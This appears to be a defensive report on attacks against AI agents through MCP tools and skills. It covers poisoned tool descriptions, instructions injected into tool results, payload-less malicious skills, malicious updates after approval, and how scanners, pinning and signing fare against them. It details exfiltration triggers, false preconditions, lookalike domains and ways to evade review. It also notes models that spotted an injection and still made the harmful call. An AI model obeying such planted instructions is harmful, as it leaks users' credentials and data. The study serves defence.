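Attackers can put text that redirects an agent in a tool's description, in the results a tool returns, or in a skill. Where they put it affects when it reaches the model and whose permissions the attack uses.

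### Instructions in a tool's description

Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history*, an April 2025 post from a security company, describes a tool that poses as a spell-checker with a compliance function. The theft goes like this:

1. The user connects the server, and the host loads the tool's description. It contains a standing instruction to call the tool, with the whole conversation as its input, once a certain phrase appears.
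2. The user works normally. Perhaps they paste in an access key while fixing a bug, or the agent looks up a customer record with another tool. Both stay in the context.
3. The user types the phrase, which in the demonstration is "thank you".
4. The model calls the spell-checker and copies the conversation into the input, including the results of other tools.
5. The host passes the input to the server, as it would for any call, and the attacker has the conversation.

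The description changes whether the model calls the tool and what it writes in the tool's input. The theft needs no special permission, since every tool can receive inputs. The protocol's principle that servers should not read the whole conversation doesn't help, because the model itself writes the conversation into that input. A domain allowlist may not help either. If the server is remote, the user has chosen to connect to it, so any allowlist that covers this connection has to include the attacker's host.

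The trigger phrase makes the tool hard to catch by testing, because someone who tries it on a few sentences sees a working spell-checker. The trigger can also be a pattern, such as the format of a bank account number or a cloud access key, so that the tool collects only conversations containing such data. Trail of Bits argues that attackers would prefer this method to running commands on the victim's computer, which is easier to detect and may reach only an isolated container. An approval prompt could still expose the theft, because the input would be far longer than a spell-checker needs. The post gives no success rate.

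Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models follow poisoned tool descriptions in *When the Manual Lies*. Their benchmark, MCP-TDP, has 32 test cases in an isolated environment, with harms ranging from deleting files to uploading them. Each model was given an ordinary request, such as summarising a document, and was tested on every case five times. Scripts collected changed files and server logs, and a person then checked whether the harm had happened. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which it had.

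GPT-4o carried out the hidden instruction in 99.7% of runs and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 98.0%. DeepSeek R1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were close to 90%, followed by DeepSeek V3 (84.8%), QwQ 32B (81.7%) and Qwen3 32B (72.3%). Every model also completed the user's own request more than 90% of the time, so a failed task would rarely have made users suspicious.

Claude models sometimes refused after noticing that a description asked for something unrelated to the task, such as an SSH key, but the study does not count these refusals. DeepSeek and Claude models sometimes noticed the harm afterwards and repaired it, for example by restoring a deleted file. The study presents this self-correction as a promising defence, but it has little value against exfiltration because the model cannot take back a key it has already sent.

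The benchmark also tested a filter based on Llama Guard, a model that screens text for harmful content. The filter lowered GPT-4o's rate to 84.4%, while Gemini's rose from 98.0% to 99.8%. The study concludes that such filters can be counterproductive, but the rise is about three runs in 160.

### A trusted tool that does the attacker's work

In the conversation theft, the model calls the malicious tool, so the tool's name appears in the log and in any approval prompt. Li and colleagues' method, MCP-ITP, avoids this by getting the model to call a legitimate tool instead. The poisoned description makes a false claim about the legitimate tool, such as that company policy requires the agent to call it before doing what the user asked. In their example, the user asks to read a file, and the model instead calls a file-writing tool and changes an SSH key.

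The poisoned tool's description enters the context, but the tool itself is never called. The description changes which of the other tools the model chooses, and the harmful call then uses the permissions of a tool that the user trusts. In the running example, the call could use the company's mail account. The log would show a call to the approved email tool and none to the text-cleaner. Sandboxing the text-cleaner would not help, because its server only has to supply a description.

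Li and colleagues used three models to write these descriptions automatically. DeepSeek-V3 proposed candidates, a small Qwen3 model judged whether they looked malicious, and a larger Qwen3 model acted as the agent. DeepSeek-V3 then revised the best candidate using feedback from both Qwen3 models, for up to three rounds. The researchers tested the finished descriptions on nine models, three of them with reasoning both on and off, using 548 cases from MCPTox, a dataset based on 45 real MCP servers.

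The attack succeeded in 84.2% of cases with GPT-3.5-turbo, 82.9% with o1-mini, 78.4% with DeepSeek-V3 and 47.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The lowest rate was 7.4%, for Qwen3-8b with reasoning off. Automation made a large difference for some models. The handwritten descriptions in MCPTox had succeeded in only 48.2% of cases with GPT-3.5-turbo. Automation also made the descriptions hard to detect. Tencent's scanner flagged at most 1% of them, and a second detection method flagged 22% to 31%, depending on the model it used.

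Reasoning made the Qwen3 models much easier to manipulate. Turning it on raised the rate for Qwen3-32b from 28.8% to 69.9%. The researchers take this as a sign that more capable models are more vulnerable, since a model has to understand a false precondition before it can act on it. Their results only partly support this, because Qwen3-235b, the largest of the three models, was less vulnerable than Qwen3-32b with reasoning on or off.

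With reasoning off, Qwen3-235b called the poisoned tool itself in 53.7% of cases. The study counts these as failed attacks because the attack was meant to leave that tool unused, but the attacker's server would still have received the call and its inputs. The study doesn't report refusals separately. It groups them with calls to unrelated tools, and this combined category ranged from 0% to 28.1% of cases.

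The scores also don't measure how much data would have leaked. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) point out in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* that MCP-ITP measures whether the model requests the targeted call but doesn't check whether the call causes harm.

### Instructions in a tool's output

A tool can have an accurate description and put the instruction in its results instead. The text-cleaning tool might return the cleaned paragraph along with a request to include the configuration file in the next email. The host adds the whole result to the context, where it can change the model's next call. That call can use any tool or account available to the agent.

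Reviewing a tool's definition before installation cannot catch malicious text in its results, because the server writes each result later and can vary it by user. The tool's author may also be innocent, as when a GitHub connector loads someone else's poisoned README. Anthropic adds that logs are little help afterwards, since they show only a successful call that the agent had permission to make. It therefore prefers to inspect results before the model reads them, although this takes time and misses some attacks.

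Models differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to these attacks. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models against 25 types of attack on MCP systems, using the same agent software each time. Malicious content in tool results succeeded in 20% of trials with Claude Opus 4.7, 47% with GPT-5.5, and 100% with Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.3. When the instructions were in files the model read, the rate was 0% for Opus 4.7 and 100% for GPT-5.5. Each of these figures comes from only 15 trials. A language model judged the outcome for most of the attack types, and a second judge agreed with it 84% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

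### Skills that lead the agent to write the harmful code

A skill's instructions enter the context when the agent loads it, and the model is meant to follow them. *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes malicious skills that contain no code. They describe a harmful step in ordinary language, as if it were a routine compliance or monitoring requirement. During an unrelated task, the agent works out what code the step needs, includes it in its own program, and runs that program through its shell with the user's permissions.

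The study combined 12 such skills with 50 ordinary programming tasks, for 600 cases. Half the cases aimed to steal the machine's environment variables, and the other half aimed to make the agent download and run the attacker's code. The researchers counted a complete leak only if their own server received exactly the data they were after. They ran all the cases with three models in each of three agents:

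| Model | OpenClaw: complete leak / attacker's code ran | Claude Code: complete leak / attacker's code ran | Codex: complete leak / attacker's code ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 65% / 40% | 44% / 5% | 78% / 47% |
| GLM-5 | 57% / 52% | 38% / 3% | 63% / 23% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 28% / 67% | 42% / 64% | 38% / 62% |

The study credits Claude Code's restrictions for the low rates of code execution with GPT-5.4 mini and GLM-5. But MiniMax-M2.7 ran the attacker's code in 64% of cases in the same agent, so those restrictions cannot be the whole explanation. Model refusals probably account for some of the difference. In one recorded case, the model recognised that the skill's instructions involved fetching and running unknown code, and stopped. The study does not report how often this happened.

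It also argues that better-aligned models are more vulnerable, on the grounds that GPT-5.4 mini had the highest average rate of complete leaks. Three models are too few to support this, and the partial leaks suggest a simpler explanation, that GPT-5.4 mini was better at finding the right data. MiniMax-M2.7 often connected to the attacker's server but sent harmless details about the machine, apparently because it had misunderstood which data the skill meant. With complete and partial leaks combined, the models sent something at similar average rates: 82% for GPT-5.4 mini, 77% for GLM-5 and 85% for MiniMax-M2.7.

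An agent can comply even when a skill file contains the harmful command outright. In tests of such files in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026), Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, ran the command or showed that it intended to in about 96% of runs. For Qwen Code, the rate was between 68% and 77%, depending on which model had written the skill file.

Leaving out the code gets the skill past scanners. SkillScan and LLM Guard flagged none of the original payload-less skills. When skills were made with an earlier method that embeds code in the documentation, SkillScan flagged 92% of them and LLM Guard flagged nearly 100%.

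These rates assume the user has installed the skill and the agent has loaded it. They also come from test containers that let the agent connect to the attacker's server. A domain allowlist on the agent's shell could have blocked that connection, since nobody would have approved the address.

### Results on newer models

MCP-TDP and MCP-ITP mostly tested models from 2025 or earlier, and the payload-less skills study did not include the strongest models of 2026. Shaikh and Montaruli ran a more current test in July 2026, putting 18 models through 45 poisoned-tool scenarios. Each agent had a malicious server, a legitimate server with file and web tools, and a folder containing a planted secret. An attack succeeded if the agent made a call that served the attacker's goal or if a request reached the attacker's address.

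| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times in 530 trials, citing the poisoned description. Sonnet 5 was less consistent. In four of the ten attacks that succeeded against it, the model identified the prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

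These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that capability makes models vulnerable. The newer Claude models did far better than the older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did worse than Mistral Large 2, at twice the rate. Shaikh and Montaruli think each provider's safety training is the most likely cause, though they did not test this directly.

The software around the model made much less difference. The researchers repeated the test in 12 frameworks, the code libraries and interfaces developers use to build agents, and nine had pooled success rates between 23% and 26%. None of the 12 checked tool descriptions for instructions. The researchers reported such problems to four organisations, and all four declined to treat them as vulnerabilities. The maintainers of the protocol's software kit replied that the protection against descriptions changing after approval is for the host to have tool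 calls reviewed. In practice, this often means approval prompts, which users rarely refuse.

Anthropic's figures also show a marked improvement. It tested Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that measures whether agents follow injected instructions. Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, and 5–6% when they had 100 attempts and could adapt to what had failed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan results for Opus 4.5 of 4.7% for one attempt and 63% for 100. If the two tests are comparable, the improvement is large.

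The trend continued with Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 2.8% against Fable 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

### Why a model can score both 0% and 40%

The choice of models explains much of the gap between these figures and the rates above 80%. MCP-ITP, for instance, included no Claude model. Results for a single model can also differ widely depending on the instructions in the text.

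In the tests by Birhan and colleagues, Opus 4.7 never followed descriptions that altered the user's inputs. But when a description required a needless call to another tool first, Opus 4.7 complied in 40% of trials and GPT-5.5 in 80%. An instruction to call one approved tool before another is less conspicuous than an instruction to send a secret file to a stranger, because it looks like normal documentation and many legitimate tools have such requirements. MCP-ITP uses the same kind of false requirement. The 40% is not comparable with Anthropic's 0.1%, because a needless call is not itself theft, but it shows where a resistant model is still weak.

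The apparent source of the instruction matters too. In February 2026, as part of an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded a colleague to paste a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like ordinary setup instructions but included a step that sent cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences rely on what the user appears to want, and here the user had entered the instruction. A skill is similar because the user chose to install it, so a model that resists hidden text on a web page may still follow a malicious skill.

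Finally, an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt against Opus 4.7 had an independent 0.1% chance of success, at least one of 100 would succeed about 9.5% of the time. The measured 5–6% is lower, which suggests that adapting the attack helped little beyond repeating it, though the rounding in "about 0.1%" makes this comparison rough. For Opus 4.5, the same calculation gives 99% after 100 attempts, well above the measured 63%, which suggests that some attacks keep failing however often someone repeats them.

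Fixed tests don't capture this persistence. Shaikh and Montaruli used the same scenarios for every model and based them on published techniques, and they acknowledge that some models may therefore have seen similar attacks in training. Someone who publishes a malicious tool can also test it privately first. MCP-ITP refined its descriptions against a single stand-in model, but an attacker could use the model their victims use and release only the version that works best. Every session that loads the tool is then another attempt, with no further work by the attacker. A description that worked once in 1,000 sessions would succeed about ten times if 10,000 sessions loaded it.

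## Scanning tools before installation

A scanner examines a tool's files for signs that the tool is malicious. Marketplaces run scanners when someone uploads a tool, and users can run one themselves before they install it. A scanner's recall is the share of malicious tools it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless tools it flags. As Bandit's results in MalTool showed, both measures are needed to judge how well a scanner works.

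### What scanners look for

The simplest scanners match known patterns. They compare files with fingerprints of earlier malware, or search for risky operations such as reading a file of cloud keys. This is fast and takes little computing power, and anyone can read the rules. It fails when an attacker writes the operation in a form the rules don't cover or, as with payload-less skills, describes it in ordinary language. Pattern matching also doesn't show why a tool does something, and few of the matches Liu and colleagues found proved to be malicious.

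Other scanners give the files to a language model. The model can compare what a tool does with what it is supposed to do, and so flag a spell-checker that reads SSH keys. But the tool's author wrote the text that the model reads. *MalSkills* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that injected instructions or a plausible cover story can mislead the reviewing model.

A few systems also run the tool in isolation, which works only if the tool does something malicious during the test. Wang and colleagues could still retrieve 57 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed. The public version of the original detection pipeline detected six of those 57. This may be because the attackers' servers had since gone offline, but a scanner would have the same problem with any server that was off during the test.

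### Following data from file to file

A skill's instructions, settings and scripts can each look harmless but steal data when combined. Wang and colleagues give the example of a skill for fixing remote-access problems. Its instructions have the agent prepare a bundle of diagnostic files. A settings file adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle and sets an upload address, and a script uploads whatever the bundle contains. A scanner that checks one file at a time would find a file being read and a file being sent, both normal for a troubleshooting tool.

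Their scanner, MalSkills, connects the files in three stages:

1. It lists every sensitive operation in the skill, such as running a command, reading a file or contacting a host. Fixed rules find most of these, and a language model looks for ones that the instructions only imply.
2. It traces the data that each operation uses and builds a graph of the connections. In the example, the graph links the credentials file to the upload.
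3. It compares the graph with known attack patterns, then has a language model judge whether the connected operations make sense for the skill's stated purpose.

The researchers tested it on 100 malicious and 100 popular harmless skills from ClawHub, alongside five other scanners.

| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged, of 100 | Harmless skills flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MalSkills | 92 | 5 |
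| Cisco Skill Scanner | 93 | 22 |
| Caterpillar | 82 | 40 |
| Skill-Sec-Scan | 40 | 50 |
| Pipeline from Liu and colleagues | 9 | 10 |
| Nova-Proximity | 4 | 25 |

Cisco's scanner has a recall of 96% in the study because the calculation leaves out skills that the scanner rated only "suspicious". Whether or not those skills are counted, MalSkills has the advantage of fewer false alarms, mostly because of the language model's judgement in the third stage. Without that judgement, MalSkills flagged 49 of the harmless skills. The table shows results with GPT-5.3 Codex as the language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, recall fell to 70% and false alarms rose to 14%.

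The 92% is probably optimistic for new attacks, because all the malicious skills came from incidents that had already been reported. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many of these skills behave fairly openly. The eight that MalSkills missed included some whose documentation sent users to an outside download, which is how ClawHavoc worked.

Wang and colleagues then used MalSkills to scan 150,108 skills from seven registries. It flagged 620, and reviewers confirmed 400 of them as malicious. Of those, 262 were on ClawHub, skills.sh and Skills Directory, which all say they run their own security checks. Nobody reviewed the other 149,488 skills, so the scan's recall is unknown.

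### Following the model's attention

Scanning every skill in a marketplace with a strong language model costs money, and the model can miss a short malicious passage in pages of ordinary documentation. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) addresses both problems by using attention to choose which passages the strong model reads. Attention is the part of a language model that sets how much weight each piece of text gets when the model processes the rest. The premise is that an injected instruction must draw a lot of attention for the model to follow it.

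The detector first splits a skill into paragraphs, list items, code blocks and similar pieces. A very small model with half a billion parameters reads the skill, and the detector ranks the pieces by the attention they received. A much stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then scores the top five. If any score is above a set threshold, the detector flags the skill.

The laboratory test had 141 skills, and the researchers had inserted a malicious instruction into 21 of them. The detector flagged 11 of the 21, a recall of 52%, and none of the 120 harmless skills. It flagged 12 when the judge read the top ten pieces of each skill instead of the top five. The same judge flagged 10 when it read every piece, so the attention step saved money without any clear effect on recall. That step had put the malicious piece in the top five for 18 of the 21 skills, so most of the misses happened because the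 judge read the malicious piece and did not flag it.

The detector measures attention in one small public model, but the victim's agent may use a different one. An attacker could look for wording that draws little attention in the small model but still works on a larger one. The study does not test this.

Etteib and colleagues also scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces, at a cost of about $34 for the judge. Two reviewers examined 359 flagged skills. They classed 131 as malicious, 80 as tools for security testing or attack, and 27 as false alarms, and could not classify the other 121. The study's headline precision of 83% counts only the malicious skills and the false alarms. Confirmed malicious skills made up 36% of all those examined. The true precision depends mostly on how many of the 121 unclassified skills are malicious.

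The researchers describe 82 of the 131 confirmed skills (63%) as "hidden malicious skills", meaning that they pose as something useful and conceal what else they do. One posed as a secure backup for credentials and uploaded the user's private keys. The other 49 were openly malicious, some with words such as "stealer" in the title, and the researchers suspect that people published them for testing. The disguised share of all malicious skills could be higher than 63%, since disguised ones are presumably harder to detect.

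The attention-based detector found 68 of the 82 disguised skills. The same judge found 37 when it read each skill in full, which suggests that long documentation distracts it. Full reading caught some one-line installers that the detector missed because it had not separated them from the surrounding text. All 82 were found by at least one of the two methods, so these counts don't show what share of all disguised skills either method would catch.

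On a smaller sample of 65 malicious and 13 harmless skills, the attention-based detector flagged 62 of the malicious ones and Cisco's scanner flagged 10. The sample came from skills already flagged in the large scan, which favours the attention-based detector. That detector also flagged 7 of the 13 harmless skills, while Cisco's scanner flagged none.

Cisco's scanner had a recall of 96% in one study and 15% in the other. The two studies used different malicious skills and may have used different scanner settings. Wang and colleagues ran the scanner with a language model, while Etteib and colleagues may have run it without one, since they group it with keyword scanners. To interpret a scanner's recall figure, a buyer needs to know what was in the test set and which options were on.

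### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when few tools are malicious. In a hypothetical marketplace of 10,000 skills, 1% of them malicious, a scanner with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 90 of the 100 malicious skills and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only about 15% of its 585 flags would be correct, and it would miss ten malicious skills.

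The result depends heavily on the 1%. Liu and colleagues measured 0.16%. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a study by the security company Snyk, confirmed 76 malicious payloads in 3,984 skills, or about 1.9% if each was in a different skill. The same imaginary scanner would do as follows at each rate:

| Share of skills that are malicious | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | Share of flags that are right |
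|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 14 | 499 | 3% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1.9% | 171 | 490 | 26% |

Better recall would hardly help. If 1% of 10,000 skills are malicious, a scanner that caught all 100 would still raise 495 false alarms at a 5% false-alarm rate. Cutting that rate to 0.5% would leave about 50 false alarms, and most flags would then be correct.

MalSkills raised fewer false alarms in practice than its benchmark suggests. At the benchmark's 5% false-alarm rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 7,500 of the 150,108 skills, but reviewers rejected only 220 of its flags. The benchmark's harmless skills were popular ones, which may do more than the average skill and so look riskier. A marketplace can have people review 620 flags, but probably not thousands, and if it automatically blocks every flagged skill, it will remove many harmless ones.

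### AIR's test skill

In June 2026 AIR, the company behind the SkillJacking figures, published an experiment aimed at what scanners don't examine. It had written a skill called brand-landingpage that interviews users about their brand and then builds a web page with Stitch, a design tool from Google. According to The Hacker News (2026), the experiment went like this:

1. AIR submitted the skill to a skill collection on GitHub with about 36,000 stars. The collection accepted it after a few days, so the skill appeared with the stars of the whole collection.
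2. AIR advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.
3. The skill told the agent to install Stitch's software by following the documentation at a link. The address looked like Google's but belonged to AIR. At first it led to the genuine documentation.
4. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page. The new one told agents to download and run a script, which sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else.

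AIR says scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those built into skills.sh all rated the skill safe. The scanners examined only the files in the package, which never changed. Following the link during the review would not have helped, because it still led to real documentation. A scanner could have caught the skill by checking who owned the address.

Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, found the experiment's submission, review and skill file on GitHub. The skill file was still available in September. Only the address in its setup instructions was wrong, and Hoppe notes that an honest author might otherwise have written the same instructions for new software.

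A public scan record supports part of AIR's account. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), from one of the scanners that skills.sh uses, rated a copy of the skill safe on 23 April. It mentioned the lookalike address, which was the decisive clue, but misidentified it as "the vendor's domain". On 2 May, Gen Agent Trust Hub also passed the copy in the popular collection.

The headline of Constantin (2026), *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, is too broad if it covers near-copies of the skill. ClawHub's own scanner rated one near-copy "suspicious" on 19 April, partly because it might install software from a source it had not declared (ClawHub, *Brand Frontend*, 2026). A mirror of that near-copy, Implexa's *Brand Landing Page Designer*, has nearly the same text as AIR's skill but uses a different lookalike address. It is unclear whether AIR published the near-copy.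 ClawHub also lists seven low or medium findings from NVIDIA's scanner, including one about installing software before the user agrees. Neither scanner identified the lookalike address as fake, and all 64 antivirus programs on VirusTotal passed the near-copy.

The number of agents is harder to check. AIR says it reached about 26,000, some on corporate accounts, based on the email addresses that the script sent back, but only AIR has those records. The public counter on skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026) shows 39,900 installations, which makes wide distribution credible, though some may have come after the experiment. The counter also does not show how many agents opened the link after AIR changed the page.

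### What scanning removes

Scanning works best against attackers who publish the same thing many times. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 reported malicious skills from ClawHub's history, of which 100 remained after they removed exact duplicates. Once someone has identified one copy, a fingerprint is enough to find the rest with almost no risk of a false alarm. VirusTotal (2026) analysed 314 skills from a single ClawHub account that consistently used legitimate-looking skills to deliver malware. Unit 42 reports that ClawHub has since removed the skills from such early campaigns or marked them as malicious. This protects many users with little effort and forces attackers to do more work for each skill.

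An attacker who does that work has a good chance of getting through. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) describes how the company got malicious skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. Three of its four test skills took less than an hour in total to devise and build. Trail of Bits also read the scanners' source code, which an attacker can do just as easily. Recall on a fixed test set does little to predict how well a scanner will stop an attacker who can keep changing a skill until it passes.

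If the text-cleaning tool passes a scan, it is therefore probably not a copy of known malware. But the developer still does not know whether someone wrote it to pass that scanner, or what its next version will contain.

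## Updates after approval: pinning and signing

Approval attaches to a tool's name, so the developer's approval of the text-cleaning tool can carry over to a new version that nobody has reviewed. Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) call this the tool update gap in *Beyond Prompt Injection*. They tested seven agent frameworks, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that in all seven, a tool could keep its permissions after its code changed.

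Users can't rely on an approval prompt for each call to reveal changed code, because the tool name and inputs it shows can stay the same. The code may change when a package manager fetches the latest version, a local server restarts, or the client reconnects to a remote server.

### Harm at installation and harm by update

Kan and colleagues classify malicious tools by when the harm arrives and by what carries it out:

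| | The tool's code does the harm | Text leads the model to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Present when the user approves the tool | A trojaned tool, like those in MalTool | A poisoned description or skill |
| Added by a later update | ETUDE, and postmark-mcp before it | A description or skill that changes after approval, like the copies on skills.sh |

A reviewer may catch the tools in the top row, because the harmful part is already present before anyone uses them. The tools in the bottom row are harmless when reviewed and become harmful in a later change, which security researchers often call a rug pull.

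Kan and colleagues built an attack called ETUDE (Exploiting Tool Updates for Direct Execution) to test harmful code added by an update.

### The ETUDE experiment

The main test used a tool much like the developer's text-cleaner. It fixed line endings, removed stray spaces and collapsed repeated blank lines. The approved version did nothing else. The update still cleaned the text correctly, but during the same call it also did one of three harmful things:

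- It read a separate file of fake credentials and sent the contents to a receiver that stood in for the attacker's.
- It placed an order through a test service.
- It overwrote a research note.

The researchers tested each harmful goal in each of the seven frameworks, always using GLM-5.3-Flash. Each combination had five rounds of 20 tasks, for 2,100 trials in all. They counted a trial as successful only if they found independent evidence, such as a matching file at the receiver or a new order in the service's records.

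For comparison, the researchers tested the other three kinds of attack in the table. They added a code reviewer, based on Cisco's scanner, which the frameworks do not include by default. It checked each tool before its first use but did not check updates. The reviewer stopped every tool whose code was malicious from the start and most of those with malicious text, leaving success rates of 0% and about 3%. Malicious text added by an update succeeded in 20.2% of trials. ETUDE succeeded in 2,098 of 2,100 trials, which they report as 100%, and users still received their cleaned text 99.6% of the time.

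A program that is already running with the permissions it needs will normally do whatever its author wrote, so the 100% result is not very surprising. The more useful finding is that all seven frameworks ran the changed code under the old approval.

The 20.2% figure is much less reliable. In five of the 21 combinations of framework and goal, the attack succeeded in all 20 tasks of one round and in none of the other four rounds. Trials in the same round were clearly not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than 2,100. Results also depended heavily on the framework. With the same model and the same kind of malicious text, Claude Code made the extra tool call in 297 of 300 tasks and OpenCode in none, whereas Shaikh and Montaruli had found only small differences between most frameworks. The model also mattered, as attacks using updated text never obtained the credentials in any of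 the seven frameworks when they ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning turned on.

ETUDE depended much less on the model. Across four model settings, it stole the credentials in 96.4% of trials on average. Its failures with other tools mostly had mundane causes. The researchers traced 33 failures of a tool that calculates statistics from spreadsheets to malformed input from the model, which stopped the tool before it could do its job or carry out the attack. The paper's abstract gives an overall success rate of 97.6% but doesn't specify which tests it averages.

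Kan and colleagues wrote the tools themselves, so the experiment does not measure how often real publishers do this. They also kept all network traffic on the test machine and did not test a domain allowlist or any other network filter. A filter that covered the tool's process could have stopped the credentials from reaching an unapproved host, but it would not have protected the research note.

### Checking each update

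Because approval at installation may not be enough, Kan and colleagues tried three ways of checking every update as well.

A simple check accepts an update only if the new file closely resembles the approved one. The researchers used TLSH, a method that gives similar files similar fingerprints, to score how much each update changed the file. They compared their three malicious updates with 40 honest ones, half of them small edits and half new features. The honest updates scored between 1 and 221, and the malicious ones scored 145, 156 and 233. A limit strict enough to block all three attacks also blocked 22 honest updates, including every new feature. When the limit was loosened to accept all the honest updates, it blocked only the attack that overwrote the research note.

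No other limit would have separated the two groups, and an attacker can make the malicious change smaller. In a separate test on GitHub's own MCP server, the researchers added a harmful function to one file and got a score of 3. In a real release of that server, 16 of the 17 changed files scored between 1 and 14.

Code review did much better, as long as the code was readable. When Cisco's scanner checked updates too, it rejected 98.3% of the malicious ones and passed all 100 honest ones. After the researchers obfuscated the code, so that it ran as before but was hard to read, the scanner rejected only 6.7% of malicious updates, and the attack succeeded in 85.0% of trials. The scanner also rejected 7 of 100 honest obfuscated updates, almost the same rate, so its verdicts barely helped distinguish malicious updates from honest ones.

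Two other scanners could not distinguish malicious updates from benign ones. SkillFortify rejected every readable package and accepted every obfuscated one, whether or not it was malicious. NVIDIA's SkillSpector did the opposite. The test was small, with three malicious packages and 20 benign ones in each form.

SkillSpector in effect rejected code that nobody can read, and a marketplace might reasonably choose to ban such code. The ban would exclude honest publishers who protect their code, but Cisco's scanner did very well on the readable code that remained.

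The researchers also tried runtime auditing, which means running the updated tool in isolation and watching what it does. The audit raised an alert in all 30 runs of malicious updates and in none of the 30 runs of harmless versions. Obfuscation made no difference because the audit relies on the tool's actions rather than its code.

The audit failed, however, against a variant that the researchers built to do harm only under certain conditions. The variant passed all ten audits and then did harm in all ten ordinary runs. Code review rejected the readable form but approved the obfuscated one, so an attacker who combined obfuscation with conditional behaviour could pass both checks.

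Kan and colleagues also cite cost as a drawback of auditing. In a test with long documents, an audit took 113 seconds on average and cost about $0.007 in model fees, compared with 18 seconds and $0.005 for a code review. That seems cheap for a marketplace, which could audit each release once for everyone who installs it. Even a hundred audits of one update under different conditions would cost about 70 cents, though knowing which conditions to try is a harder problem.

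### What pins, signatures and build records prove

Kan and colleagues conclude that approval should apply only to the exact code that someone examined, so that any change to the code cancels it. With pinning, the user enforces this by recording a hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents) and refusing any file with a different hash. This catches even small changes that a similarity score would tolerate.

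Publishers and registries offer other guarantees that people often treat as interchangeable with a pin. A publisher can sign a release with a private key, so anyone with the matching public key can verify who released it. A build service can issue provenance, a signed record that lets users verify where and how a package was built (GitHub, 2025).

| Control | What it proves | What can still go wrong |
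|---|---|---|
| Pinning to a hash | The file is identical to the one the user chose | The reviewer missed something, or the tool fetches other content when it runs |
| Publisher's signature | Someone with the publisher's key released the file | An attacker has the key, or the publisher is the attacker |
| Build provenance | A particular repository and build process produced the file | An attacker changed the repository or interfered with the build |
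| Signed tool definition | The tool's name, description and input format match what the provider signed | The code behind the definition has changed |

None of these controls proves that a tool behaves well. A malicious publisher can release a trojaned tool with a valid signature and accurate provenance, and a user can pin it, so pinning is only as reliable as the review done beforehand. The pin also has to cover the tool's dependencies. It can't cover web pages that the tool reads later, and AIR's test skill relied on such a page to change its behaviour while its files stayed the same.

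Two attacks in 2026 showed the limits of controls on publishing. On 1 June, more than 30 npm packages from Red Hat's cloud services appeared containing a worm that steals credentials. According to Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, the attacker used a maintainer's compromised account to put a fake release workflow on temporary branches, parallel copies of the project's code. The packages had valid provenance because the project's own publishing system had accepted the workflow. The rules protecting the main branch made no difference because the attacker never touched it. A user who required releases to come from the main branch, not just the right repository, might have caught the attack.

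SLSA (2026), the project behind a common standard for provenance, traces the May attack on TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries, to a pull request rather than a maintainer's account. An automated check ran the attacker's code from the pull request with the trusted repository's permissions, and the code planted files in a cache that later builds reused. When the release process loaded those files, the attacker's code took the process's temporary publishing credential and used it to publish to npm.

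### Signed definitions and remote tools

In 2025, Manish Bhatt, Vineeth Sai Narajala and Idan Habler proposed ETDI, a scheme to control changes to tool definitions. According to Kan and colleagues' summary, it adds digital signatures to the definitions, tracks their versions and verifies which resources a tool may access.

Pinning and signing tool descriptions would help against a description that turns malicious after approval. If someone other than the provider changes the description, the signature no longer matches. The provider can sign its own changes, so protection against those comes from detecting the new version and asking the user to approve it again. The user then has to read the new description with some care, which is a lot to expect of people who approve most prompts.

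A signature on the definition alone would not stop ETUDE, which leaves the name, description and input format unchanged. The client would also need a hash of the code to catch that update.

The client can't calculate that hash for a remote server such as the email tool, because it never receives the code. The client could store the tool's definition at approval and ask for approval again if the definition changed. But the operator, or someone who had broken into the operator's systems, could still change what the server does with each email or put instructions in its results.

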